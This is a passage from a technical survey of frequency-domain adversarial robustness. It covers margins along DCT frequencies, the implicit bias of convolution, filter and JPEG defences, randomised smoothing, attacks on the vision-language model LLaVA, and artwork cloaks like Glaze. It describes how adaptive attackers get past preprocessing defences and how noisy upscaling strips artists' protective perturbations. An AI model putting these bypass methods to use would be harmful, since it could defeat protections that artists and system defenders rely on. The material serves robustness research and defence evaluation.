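where $\lambda$ depends on the budget. With $\lambda = 1$, a variance of 100 becomes about 102, so the weight in that direction shrinks by 2%. A variance of 0.01 becomes about 1.1, which shrinks the weight by a factor of about 110. Natural images vary least at high frequencies, so robust training suppresses those weights most. This is a result about a linear classifier and Gaussian data, and deep networks only resemble it.

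### Distances to the boundary along each frequency

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured deep networks directly. For a set of directions $S$, they define the margin of an image as the l2 length of the smallest perturbation within $S$ that changes the answer:

$$\min_{\delta \in S} \|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad F(x+\delta) \ne F(x).$$

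They estimated the margin with a version of DeepFool restricted to small groups of DCT patterns, running from low to high frequencies. A small margin means that a small perturbation at those frequencies can change the model's answer.

The first test of the method used synthetic data with 100 dimensions, only one of which distinguished the classes. The trained network's median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace orthogonal to it, which shows that the network had learned to ignore most of the uninformative directions.

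On ImageNet and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10 they were fairly even. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested whether the images or the architecture caused this pattern by swapping the low and high frequencies of every image and retraining the networks. The margins on ImageNet and MNIST largely swapped too, which is strong evidence that they depend on the information in the data. The new pattern was not an exact reversal of the old one, so the architecture may also contribute.

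Large pretrained models can instead be more vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations. When Nie and colleagues restricted perturbations of CLIP to low frequencies, they needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack did at 2/255.

Adversarial training raised the margins most at high frequencies on all three datasets, even though the perturbations used to train the CIFAR-10 network had almost no high-frequency content. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity of training to small shifts in the data. In another synthetic dataset, the classes differed by a small step in one direction and a large alternating pattern in another. When the step was below 0.2, the network barely used it and relied on the alternating pattern. Above 0.5, the network switched abruptly to the step. A small change along one direction can therefore make a network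 stop using an unrelated direction.

### How convolution shapes the weights

Two architectures that can represent the same classifiers may learn different ones. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves this for networks without nonlinear steps, which can only compute a weighted sum of the pixels, however many layers they have. A fully connected network, in which every unit has its own weight for every input, converges to the classifier with the largest l2 margin, while a convolutional network converges towards weights with few frequencies.

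The reason is that convolution in pixels becomes multiplication in frequencies. In a network with $L$ layers, the overall weight $\hat{w}_k$ at frequency $k$ is a product of $L$ numbers, one from each layer. If we measure the cost of those numbers by the sum of their squares, the cheapest way to reach a given product is to make them equally large, which costs $L|\hat{w}_k|^{2/L}$. Gradient descent favours solutions with small weights, and the theorem says that it heads towards a solution of

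$$\min_w \sum_k |\hat{w}_k|^{2/L} \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n w^\top x_n \ge 1 \text{ for every training image } n.$$

With two layers, the sum is the total amplitude. If two frequencies carry signals of strength 1.0 and 0.8, the fully connected network weights them in that proportion, whereas the convolutional network puts all its weight on the stronger one. More layers strengthen the preference for few frequencies, but the theorem then guarantees only a stationary point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement.

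The result depends on the strong assumptions that a linear classifier can separate the data, that the filters are as wide as the input, and that training drives the loss towards zero while the weights settle into a fixed direction. Gunasekar and colleagues warn that the narrower filters that practical networks use can change the result.

Sparse weights need not be high-frequency weights. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses the two-layer theorem to prove a kind of robustness that treats all frequencies alike. When an attack is limited by a cap on the perturbation's Fourier coefficients, the network withstands as large a cap on its training data as any linear classifier could, though that cap may still be small.

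The guarantee does not extend to deep networks. When Faghri and colleagues attacked robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with perturbations capped at 20/255 on each Fourier coefficient, accuracy fell almost to zero. Fooling a normally trained model with low frequencies alone required a cap of 50/255, compared with 8/255 for the other attacks.

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, extended the analysis to narrow filters. They argue that a network built from narrow filters tends to put more energy into high frequencies than one built from wide filters, because the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis implies that a filter confined to a few pixels must spread across many frequencies.

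Making a filter narrow spreads out its spectrum but does not by itself make it favour high frequencies. A filter that averages three neighbouring pixels is as narrow as a typical one, yet it responds most strongly to the lowest frequencies. When Ortega Caro and colleagues kept the filters narrow but let them differ from place to place, most of the high-frequency energy disappeared, so the network also has to reuse the same filter across the image to produce it. The architectures did not differ on MNIST, where fine detail helps little in identifying the class.

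They also added a faint signal, different for each class, to the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images. A linear network with three hidden layers of narrow convolutions learned to use it and reached 98.5% accuracy. The same design with full-width filters reached 41.0%, about the same as linear networks trained without the signal, and one with narrow filters that varied across the image reached 54.7%. When the signal was in the low frequencies, every network learned to use it.

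Deep networks showed an effect in the same direction. Perturbations against vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 had more low-frequency energy than those against a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy. Removing the weight sharing from the transformers' first layer shifted the perturbations to even lower frequencies. PGD succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every transformer, so this shift did not make the models safer.

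The link between the spectra of the weights and the perturbations is weaker than the linear theory predicts. Ortega Caro and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.50 between them, and suggest that this is because an attack needs only some of the available directions. The sign step in l-infinity attacks would also lower the correlation, even for an exactly linear model. *Frame the adversary* says that how the attack's budget, the frequency transform and the resulting pattern interact is still not fully understood.

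### What a filter does to a linear classifier

Let $P$ be a filter that keeps some frequencies and deletes the rest. If $x$ is the clean image and $\delta$ the perturbation, the classifier's score after filtering is

$$w^\top P(x+\delta) + b = (w^\top P x + b) + (Pw)^\top \delta.$$

The filter has moved from the perturbation to the weights. An adaptive attacker faces an ordinary linear classifier with weights $Pw$, so the l2 distance from the image to the decision boundary changes as follows:

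$$\frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w\|_2} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{|w^\top P x + b|}{\|Pw\|_2}.$$

Suppose the filter keeps 25% of the energy in $w$. Energy is squared length, so $\|Pw\|_2$ is half of $\|w\|_2$. If the clean image's score stays the same, its distance to the decision boundary doubles. The attacker then needs a perturbation twice as large, which is a real gain for the defender, but such a perturbation always exists.

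More generally, let $q$ be the share of the weights' energy that the filter keeps, and $s$ the share of the clean score that it keeps. The filter multiplies the distance by $s/\sqrt{q}$, so it helps only if $s$ is greater than $\sqrt{q}$. In the invented example that introduced the hypothesis, the low frequencies hold a quarter of the energy and 0.4 of the clean score, so the filter multiplies the distance by $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ and makes the classifier easier to attack.

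The filter looks more effective when tested against an attacker who doesn't know about it. That attacker's perturbation follows $w$ instead of $Pw$, so the filter reduces its effect on the score to a fraction $q$ of the original. An adaptive attacker's best effect falls only to $\sqrt{q}$. With $q = 0.25$ and an unchanged clean score, the unaware attacker needs four times the original budget and the adaptive attacker needs twice. Two correct tests of the same filter on the same classifier can therefore report different gains.

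Filtering often does change the clean score. A CIFAR-10 network tested by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues classified only 27.45% of clean images correctly when a filter kept just the lowest quarter of their DCT coefficients. Training on filtered images restored accuracy to about 90%. But in a similar experiment by Huang, Lin and colleagues, a model trained on low-frequency images still misclassified nearly every attacked image.

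The same formulas describe a Gaussian blur if $P$ shrinks each frequency by some factor instead of deleting it. JPEG compression and median smoothing are not linear, so the derivation is only a guide for them.

### Why the attacker ends up in the surviving band

A deep network $F$ has no fixed weights $w$, but the chain rule gives a similar result. With a filter in front, the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels is

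$$\nabla_x\, L\big(F(Px), y\big) = P\,\nabla_z L\big(F(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = Px}.$$

This is the network's gradient at the filtered image, with the deleted frequencies removed. An attacker who differentiates through the filter therefore gets a search direction that contains only frequencies the filter keeps. The attacker doesn't need to know which frequencies those are.

The smallest successful l2 perturbation also lies in that band, since any component outside it adds length without reaching the network. Its length is the margin that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues defined, measured at $Px$ with $S$ as the set of kept frequencies. Their results therefore suggest that a low-pass filter should do little for normally trained ImageNet networks, whose smallest margins are already at low frequencies, because it leaves the directions in which the smallest perturbations succeed. On CLIP, the filter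 removes the most efficient directions, so an attacker might need a perturbation several times larger, provided that CLIP still recognises the filtered picture.

### The l-infinity case

The argument that a filter cannot lengthen the weights holds only for l2. Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker can change every pixel by $\epsilon$ and shifts the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Faghri and colleagues state the general rule, in which each budget has a "dual" norm that measures the weights. For l-infinity this is the l1 norm, so the distance after filtering is

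$$\frac{|w^\top P x + b|}{\|Pw\|_1}.$$

A filter can increase the l1 norm. Take a row of four pixels and a classifier that looks only at the first, so that $w = (1, 0, 0, 0)$. The fastest possible wave alternates between plus and minus. Deleting it turns the weights into

$$Pw = (0.75,\; 0.25,\; -0.25,\; 0.25).$$

The l2 norm falls from 1 to 0.87, but the l1 norm rises from 1 to 1.5. On an image that contains none of the deleted wave, the clean score stays the same and the l-infinity distance shrinks by a third. Without the filter, only the attacker's change to the first pixel affected the score. The filter mixes in changes from the other three pixels, so the perturbation $\epsilon(1, 1, -1, 1)$ changes the first pixel by $1.5\epsilon$ after filtering, which is more than the budget allowed.

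Weights on real images are usually spread over many pixels. If they look roughly like random noise both before and after filtering, the l1 norm falls in about the same proportion as the l2 norm, and the filter gives a similar gain. The example shows that filtering isn't guaranteed to help, though it still can. This matters because many evaluations of filters use an l-infinity budget such as 8/255.

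### A guarantee from noise and voting

Randomised smoothing does provide a guarantee, and it takes a different approach. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer cannot change for any perturbation with an l2 length below

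$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is the probability of the most common answer, and $p_B$ is that of the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so

$$R = 0.25 \times 2.56 \approx 0.64.$$

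In the proof, the worst classifier with those probabilities is linear, and its boundary is at right angles to the perturbation. For that classifier, a perturbation of length 0.3 lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to about 0.75, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to one half, where the vote is tied. Every other classifier consistent with those probabilities does at least as well. The proof assumes nothing about the network or the attacker's knowledge.

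Gaussian noise has the same strength at every frequency, so an attacker has no noise-free band to use. The certificate covers every perturbation shorter than the certified radius $R$, whatever its spectrum. A filter's benefit, by contrast, depends on where the model's weights lie in the frequency spectrum, which a defender usually can't determine for a deep network.

Cohen and colleagues show that voting makes a linear classifier no more robust, because its answers stay the same and the certified radius equals the input's distance to the original decision boundary. Deep networks benefit because voting averages over their irregular boundaries, but only if they classify noisy images well. The noise also reduces accuracy. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, with the best noise level for each radius.

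| l2 radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 37 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 19 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44 | 12 |

A radius of 1.0 allows 1,000 pixel values to change by about 8/255 each, but an ImageNet picture has about 150,000 pixel values. The radius of 0.64 in the worked example guarantees safety against l-infinity changes of only about 3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4/255 on a 224 by 224 pixel image. The probabilities are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, so each certificate holds only with high probability.

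*Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still described randomised smoothing as the state of the art for l2 certificates, and it also described denoised smoothing, which avoids training the classifier from scratch. Denoising makes the noisy copies recognisable, and the vote over them provides the guarantee. Random resizing and similar transformations have no such proof, and they protect less as the model learns to give the same answer under all of them.

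A defender can combine a filter with smoothing. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) mentions work that reduces the dimension of the input before adding the noise. If the reduction is a frequency filter $P$, the certificate applies whenever $\|P\delta\|_2 < R$, however large the perturbation is in the deleted frequencies. The filter therefore stops attacks confined to those frequencies, but only the vote protects against perturbations in the frequencies that remain.

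### Attacks made after compression

Everything so far assumes that the attacker acts before the filter. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) reversed the order in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. They compressed an image, perturbed the compressed version and gave it directly to the classifier. They conclude that compression amplifies attacks because it shrinks the region around an image in which the classifier answers correctly.

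The linear formula shows how this could happen. Compression changes the clean image but never touches the perturbation, so the distance to the boundary becomes

$$\frac{|w^\top P x + b|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The classifier loses part of its clean score without a reduction in its weights to compensate. In the invented example, the distance would fall to 0.4 of its original value. This is not evidence against compression as a defence, where it comes after the perturbation.

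The size of the effect is much less certain. Evans and colleagues state that the budgets are identical across settings, but their list of default settings gives FGSM a budget of 0.01 on ordinary images and 0.02 on compressed ones. PGD has a budget of 2/255 (about 0.008) and five steps on ordinary images, but 0.02 and ten steps on compressed ones. If these defaults apply to the ImageNet results, which are reported without budgets, the larger budgets alone could explain much of the difference. The reported image distortion does not show which budgets were used, because for plain FGSM on ImageNet it corresponds to a typical change of about 19% of the full brightness range, which is impossible with a budget of 0.01.

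One experiment does list equal budgets. It used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with these accuracies in percent:

| Budget | FGSM | JPEG, then FGSM | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.10 | 38.20 | 3.90 |
| 0.04 | 22.80 | 19.50 | 3.30 |
| 0.06 | 10.03 | 8.46 | 1.57 |
| 0.08 | 4.50 | 3.80 | 0.70 |

The differences are small and shrink as the budget grows, although the paper's text describes them as growing. As a share of the remaining accuracy, they do grow, from 9% to about 16%. Compression also causes some mistakes without any attack, and the table does not separate these from those the attack caused.

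The labels are also inconsistent, since the scores of 10.03% and 8.46% appear in another table with a budget of 0.03 instead of 0.06. That table also contains a result in the opposite direction, where PGD left the ResNet-18 with 0.01% accuracy on ordinary images and 4.73% on compressed ones. The paper's most striking comparison, 23.4% against 8.5% for FGSM, does not match either table at any single budget.

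The paper's better evidence comes from adversarially trained CIFAR-100 models, tested at a stated budget of 8/255. Compressing first lowered accuracy by a further 7 to 9 points under FGSM and 4 to 8 points under PGD. Here too, some of the loss may come from compression alone.

The theoretical support has the inequality the wrong way round. Proposition 1 concerns the classifier with compression in front of it and states that its robust radius is at most

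$$\frac{m(C(x))}{L_f L_C},$$

where $m(C(x))$ is the margin between the top two scores on the compressed image. The Lipschitz constants $L_f$ and $L_C$ limit how fast the classifier's and the compressor's outputs can change. A limit on speed guarantees a minimum distance, just as a car that cannot exceed 100 km/h needs at least an hour to cover 100 km. Apart from a constant factor, the expression is therefore a lower bound on the radius. When it shrinks, the guarantee weakens, but the true radius may stay the same or even grow.

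The proposition also fits the experiments poorly, because it describes a perturbation added before compression, while the experiments attacked images after compressing them. JPEG's rounding makes its output jump at certain thresholds, where no finite $L_C$ exists. The same paper reports one test in the usual order, with the attack first and compression second, using an attack that did not account for compression. On the ResNet-18, compressing the attacked images raised accuracy from 23.38% to 45.86%, still far below the 79.26% on clean images.

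## Tests of image transformations against attackers who ignore them

Researchers usually test a transformation against attackers who ignore it, as Evans and colleagues did in that last experiment. The outcome depends at least as much on the size and type of the attack as on the transformation.

### How JPEG removes one perturbation and keeps another

JPEG first separates an image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually shrinks the colour channels. It then splits each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the DCT. A table assigns a step size $q(u,v)$ to each of the 64 coefficients, and JPEG rounds each coefficient to the nearest multiple of its step:

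$$\hat{C}(u,v) = q(u,v)\;\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{C(u,v)}{q(u,v)}\right).$$

The steps are larger for fine patterns because people notice errors there less. At quality 50, the standard brightness table has a step of 16 for the block's average brightness and 99 for the finest pattern.

In one example block, every clean coefficient is an exact multiple of its step, so it lies at the centre of its rounding bin and compression alone changes nothing. An attacker adds a checkerboard that moves neighbouring pixels up and down by 4 grey levels. Its largest coefficient, about 26, belongs to the finest pattern. That is less than half the pattern's step of 99, so rounding restores the clean value. The other coefficients are all below 10, and each is less than half its own step, so rounding removes the whole perturbation.

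If the attacker instead brightens all 64 pixels by 4 grey levels, only the average-brightness coefficient changes. It changes by 32, which is exactly two steps of 16, so the shift survives completely, although it has the same l-infinity size and energy as the checkerboard.

*Countering Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Gao, 2021) gives a more general condition. If no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$, no coefficient can change by more than $8\epsilon$. A quantisation step larger than $16\epsilon$ therefore removes the perturbation from a coefficient at the centre of its bin. When $\epsilon$ is 4 grey levels, the step must exceed 64, and only 25 of the 64 steps in the standard table at quality 50 do.

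Real coefficients are seldom exactly at the centre of a bin. If the clean coefficient is 30 above the centre, adding 26 takes it past the halfway point of 49.5, and rounding turns a change of 26 into one of 99. If clean coefficients were equally likely to lie anywhere in the bin, this would happen about a quarter of the time, and the average change would still be 26. JPEG removes fine perturbations in practice because the finest coefficients of most photographs are close to zero, which is the centre of a bin. JPEG should therefore work best in smooth areas, and it can amplify a perturbation where the picture is detailed.

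### Other ways to disrupt a perturbation

Reducing the bit depth rounds the pixel values themselves. For pixel values $x$ between 0 and 1 and a depth of $b$ bits, the new value is

$$\frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^b-1)\,x\big)}{2^b-1}.$$

Rounding pixel values to three bits leaves eight possible values, about 36 grey levels apart. This removes any small perturbation to a pixel near one of these values, but when a pixel is near the midpoint between two, an attacker who changes it by 1 can change the rounded value by about 36.

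A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel keeps about 29% of the amplitude of a wave that repeats every four pixels and 93% of one that repeats every 16. A median filter erases isolated changes but does not reliably remove high frequencies. For example, a 3 by 3 median filter leaves a one-pixel checkerboard on a flat background unchanged, because the window around each pixel contains five pixels of that pixel's brightness and four of the other. Non-local means, another smoothing method, averages similar patches from a wide area of the image.

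Cropping and rescaling change the position and scale of the perturbation without erasing it. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo and colleagues took 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from each 224 by 224 image, enlarged them to the original size and averaged the model's predictions. The enlargement stretches a pattern that repeats every four pixels into one that repeats about every ten, so it no longer lines up as it did in the original image.

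Their other two main defences rebuild the image. Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixel values and looks for a simple image $z$ that agrees with them:

$$\min_z\; \|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z).$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for the values it keeps and 0 elsewhere. $\mathrm{TV}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so fine ripples increase it a lot, but a sharp edge increases it no more than a gradual one of the same height. Image quilting replaces the picture with 5 by 5 pixel patches, choosing those most similar to the input from a library of one million patches taken from clean images. The attacker has not altered any pixel in the library, but the perturbation can still influence which patches the algorithm chooses.

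### Early tests of JPEG

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) noted in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* that almost all image datasets consist of JPEG files. They reasoned that a perturbation probably takes an image outside the set of pictures JPEG can produce, and that compressing it again might bring it back. They attacked the ImageNet validation images with FGSM, then compressed the results at JPEG quality 75. Their classifier, OverFeat, was right on 58% of clean images.

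With a budget of 1/255, the attack reduced accuracy to 23% and JPEG restored it to 48%. With a budget of 10/255, JPEG raised accuracy only from 9% to 17%. The rounding example suggests that this is because larger perturbations survive JPEG's rounding. At quality 75, the rounding step for the finest pattern is about 50, so a checkerboard of 1 grey level, with a coefficient of about 6.6, disappears, while one of 10 grey levels, with a coefficient of about 66, survives.

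Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would help. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them to random positions and added them to the attacked image. Accuracy fell from 23% to 7%, so JPEG's benefit depends on which changes it makes and where.

*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared JPEG with its successor, JPEG2000. Both helped against FGSM and its iterated version, and JPEG2000 did better, especially at high compression. The paper attributes the gain mainly to suppressing high frequencies.

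*Shield* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger comparison on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The attacker had full access to a ResNet-50 but did not know about the defence. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent. The two gradient-sign attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4 grey levels.

| Transformation | No attack | Carlini–Wagner | Iterated FGSM | FGSM |
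|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 10.3 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| JPEG, quality 40 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 71.1 | 70.4 | 60.1 | 51.1 |
| Median filter, 5 × 5 | 58.5 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 49.7 |
| Total variation denoising, weight 20 | 71.9 | 71.4 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
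| SHIELD | 72.1 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 59.3 |

JPEG at quality 40 lowers clean accuracy about as much as the smaller median filter or total variation denoising, and the three are within about two points of one another in accuracy under both gradient-sign attacks. The strength of the filtering matters more than the choice among these filters. But JPEG was at least 14 times faster than the median filter and 22 times faster than total variation denoising.

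SHIELD, the group's full defence, compresses each 8 by 8 block at a randomly chosen quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80 and combines the predictions of four models retrained on compressed images. It developed from the group's *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), a preliminary study of JPEG at several compression levels. Part of its lead over plain JPEG may come from the retraining, because the attacker built the perturbations against the original model and they had to transfer to the retrained ones.

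The usual explanation of why JPEG works, that rounding removes the perturbation, does not fit the results at quality 100. The standard quantisation steps at that setting are all 1, too small for rounding to remove a brightness change of 4 grey levels. Yet accuracy under the iterated attack rose from 7.5% to 52.5%. This is probably because JPEG also shrinks the colour channels, which removes fine colour detail at any quality setting. Zhang and Gao's results also suggest this. When they skipped the colour conversion and compressed the red, green and blue channels directly, the defence was slightly weaker with small steps, though nearly twice as effective with large ones.

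### Attacks that barely succeed

JPEG at quality 100 also undid almost all of the damage from the Carlini–Wagner attack. Das and colleagues attribute this to the removal of high frequencies, but the perturbations were also very small. In their tests, FGSM perturbations, which change every pixel value by 4 grey levels, had a relative l2 length of 0.0597. Carlini–Wagner perturbations had a relative length of 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical change of about a sixth of a grey level. Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so saving the image would erase much of the perturbation.

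An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation stops just past the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can restore the correct label. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) provide evidence for this in *Feature Squeezing*. They attacked 100 correctly classified images from each of three datasets without accounting for the defence, then applied simple transformations to the results. On ImageNet, reducing the images to 4 bits per colour channel restored the correct label for 82–84% of those attacked with Carlini–Wagner, but only 4% of those attacked with iterated FGSM.

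The iterated attack changed no pixel value by more than about 1/255, although its perturbations had an average l2 length of 1.4, compared with 0.7 to 1.0. It also produced wrong answers in which the model's average confidence was 99.7%, compared with about 76%. A transformation that works well against Carlini–Wagner at its default settings may therefore do little against an attack that uses its whole perturbation budget.

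How well a transformation works also depends on the type of change the attack makes. One version of the Carlini–Wagner attack makes large changes to a few pixels. A 2 by 2 median filter restored 85% of the ImageNet pictures altered by this attack, while reducing colour to 4 bits restored 38% or 67%, depending on the attacker's target class. Reducing each pixel to black or white restored none of the attacked handwritten digits, because a change that large moves a pixel to the other colour.

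Xu and colleagues compared the model's predictions before and after each of these transformations and flagged the image if they differed too much. This detected 85% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 98% on handwritten digits, with about 5% false alarms. They did not recommend using the transformations alone, and they left robustness against adaptive attackers to further work.

### Cropping, quilting and the cost in clean accuracy

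Guo and colleagues used four methods to attack a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with full access to the network but no knowledge of the defence. They enlarged the perturbations to make the attacks much stronger than Carlini–Wagner's default. With averaging over random crops, the network still classified 40–60% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 76% of clean images. With total variation minimisation or quilting, it classified 30–40% of the attacked images correctly.

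Cropping had an advantage in this test because the network had been trained on random crops but not on the other transformations. Quilting seriously reduced accuracy on clean images, which suggests that the network misclassified some attacked images because it could not recognize quilted pictures, whether or not the perturbation was gone. Guo and colleagues therefore trained new networks on transformed images. Quilting then withstood 80–90% of attacks, but the attacker had still built them against the old network.

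In a harder test, the attacker had access to the retrained network but still ignored the transformation. The table gives accuracy in percent for perturbations with a relative l2 length of 0.06. The last column shows results for an Inception-ResNet trained on perturbations made against several models.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
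| None | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 80.3 |
| FGSM | 49.5 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 69.2 |
| Iterated FGSM | 43.9 | 41.0 | 33.2 | 5.1 |
| DeepFool | 44.9 | 44.7 | 34.5 | 1.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 22.2 |

The transformations did far better than adversarial training against three of the four attacks, in a comparison that favoured the transformations. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, the attacker had complete knowledge of the adversarially trained model but only partial knowledge of the models defended by transformations. Later attacks that accounted for the transformations reduced the accuracy of these defences to 0%.

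Even with retraining, the defences lowered clean accuracy by between 6 and 11 points compared with the ordinary ResNet-50. In the tests by Das and colleagues, without retraining, JPEG lowered it by about 3 points at quality 50 and 8 at quality 20, and the 5 by 5 median filter lowered it by 17. A defender has to transform every image, so the defences lower accuracy even on the great majority that nobody has attacked.

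Dziugaite, Das and Guo all tested this kind of preprocessing on ImageNet, and Xu and colleagues included it, so Maiya and colleagues went too far in writing that most experiments had centred on CIFAR-10. The results of Xu and colleagues give some support to Maiya's other claim, that the preprocessing was of questionable value on larger datasets. Across all the attacks they studied, a 2 by 2 median filter restored 77% of CIFAR-10 images and 68% of ImageNet images. Against iterated FGSM it restored 56% on CIFAR-10 but 28% on ImageNet, even though the ImageNet perturbations were half as large. The two classifiers also differed, so the dataset may not be the only cause.

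### JPEG in front of a vision-language model

JPEG compression still helps defend current kinds of model against attackers who ignore it. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, April 2026) compared several defences for LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. The attacks used PGD with a budget of 2/255 on two benchmarks. ImageNet-D tests object recognition in generated pictures with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, and VQA-v2 contains questions about photographs.

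| Defence | ImageNet-D | VQA-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| JPEG | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Random augmentation | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Rephrased questions (PDA) | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| JPEG and rephrased questions | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Random augmentation and rephrased questions | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Without an attack or a defence, the model scored about 0.63 on ImageNet-D and 0.86 on VQA-v2. JPEG compression therefore recovered roughly 70% of the lost accuracy on ImageNet-D and 56% on VQA-v2. Random augmentation, which varies the image slightly, did a little better.

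PDA rephrases the question, breaks it into simpler ones and combines the answers, without changing the image. Its gains add to those from JPEG, which suggests that the two methods correct partly different errors. The paper's adaptive attacks target only the rephrasing, so the JPEG scores are best read as results against an attacker who doesn't account for JPEG. The comparison omits scores with JPEG on unattacked images, so any loss of performance there is unknown.

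### Cloaks that protect artworks

Artists who use tools such as Glaze reverse the usual roles by adding perturbations to their own pictures as a defense. Anyone who wants to imitate their style can transform a picture before training a model on it. The artist has to choose the perturbation first and cannot change copies that others have already downloaded.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested three such tools, often called cloaks. Glaze and Mist attack the image generator's encoder, which compresses a picture, so that the compressed version decodes to a different style. Anti-DreamBooth attacks the part that removes noise. The researchers protected works by ten artists, trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures from each, and asked it for new images in the artist's style. Paid raters compared the results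 with imitations based on unprotected originals.

Glaze's developers considered a forger who compresses a picture with JPEG and then enlarges it with an upscaler, a model that adds plausible detail, and they reported that Glaze withstood this. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnified the blocky errors left by JPEG instead of removing them. Because the upscaler had been trained on images containing Gaussian noise, Hönig and colleagues added a little Gaussian noise instead of compressing the picture. Noisy upscaling, as this is called, greatly weakened the protection and left no visible artefacts.

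They conclude that a forger can easily bypass all three tools, and that the best imitations are indistinguishable in quality from those based on unprotected art. The raters were not professional artists, most of whom were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Switching to a different standard training script substantially weakened Glaze's protection, even without a deliberate attempt to remove it.

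Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which protects against the specific methods in the study. A new version cannot protect pictures a forger has already collected, and the forger can also try methods developed after the artist published. The survey *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024) describes a similar problem with earlier gradient-based perturbations meant to prevent deepfakes, which learned image reconstruction easily removed. A later design, Anti-Forgery, resisted reconstruction better by perturbing the picture in a different colour space.

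### Unlearnable training images

"Unlearnable" images carry perturbations meant to make them useless as training data. The perturbation acts as a shortcut, like the faint stripes in the earlier example of cats and dogs. A network that learns the pattern instead of the animals fails on ordinary pictures, which don't have the pattern. Low test accuracy therefore means the protection worked, and a transformation that defeats it raises accuracy.

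Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, found that many existing designs depend on high frequencies. In June 2026 they presented a method that spreads the effect across the whole spectrum. A small network generates the perturbations, and at each training step the method deletes a random band of frequencies from the perturbed images. The remaining frequencies must then be enough to prevent learning. The method also rewards perturbations $\delta$ for spreading their energy, as measured by the entropy

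$$H(\delta) = -\sum_{u,v} P(u,v)\log P(u,v),$$

where $P(u,v)$ is the share of the perturbation's energy at frequency $(u,v)$. Another part of the training objective passes the misleading effect of the high frequencies on to the low ones.

The next table gives the percent accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images and tested on clean ones. Random guessing would score 10%. The JPEG tests also included a low-pass filter. Learned removal used D-VAE, an autoencoder designed to separate such perturbations from the image.

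| Training images | No transformation | Low-pass filter | JPEG, quality 50 | JPEG, quality 10 | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.7 | 90.4 | 86.1 | 82.2 | 93.3 |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.4 | 23.6 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 91.4 |
| Linearly separable perturbations | 13.5 | 54.2 | 76.6 | 82.0 | 91.2 |
| Provably unlearnable examples | 10.6 | 23.6 | 31.7 | 54.8 | – |
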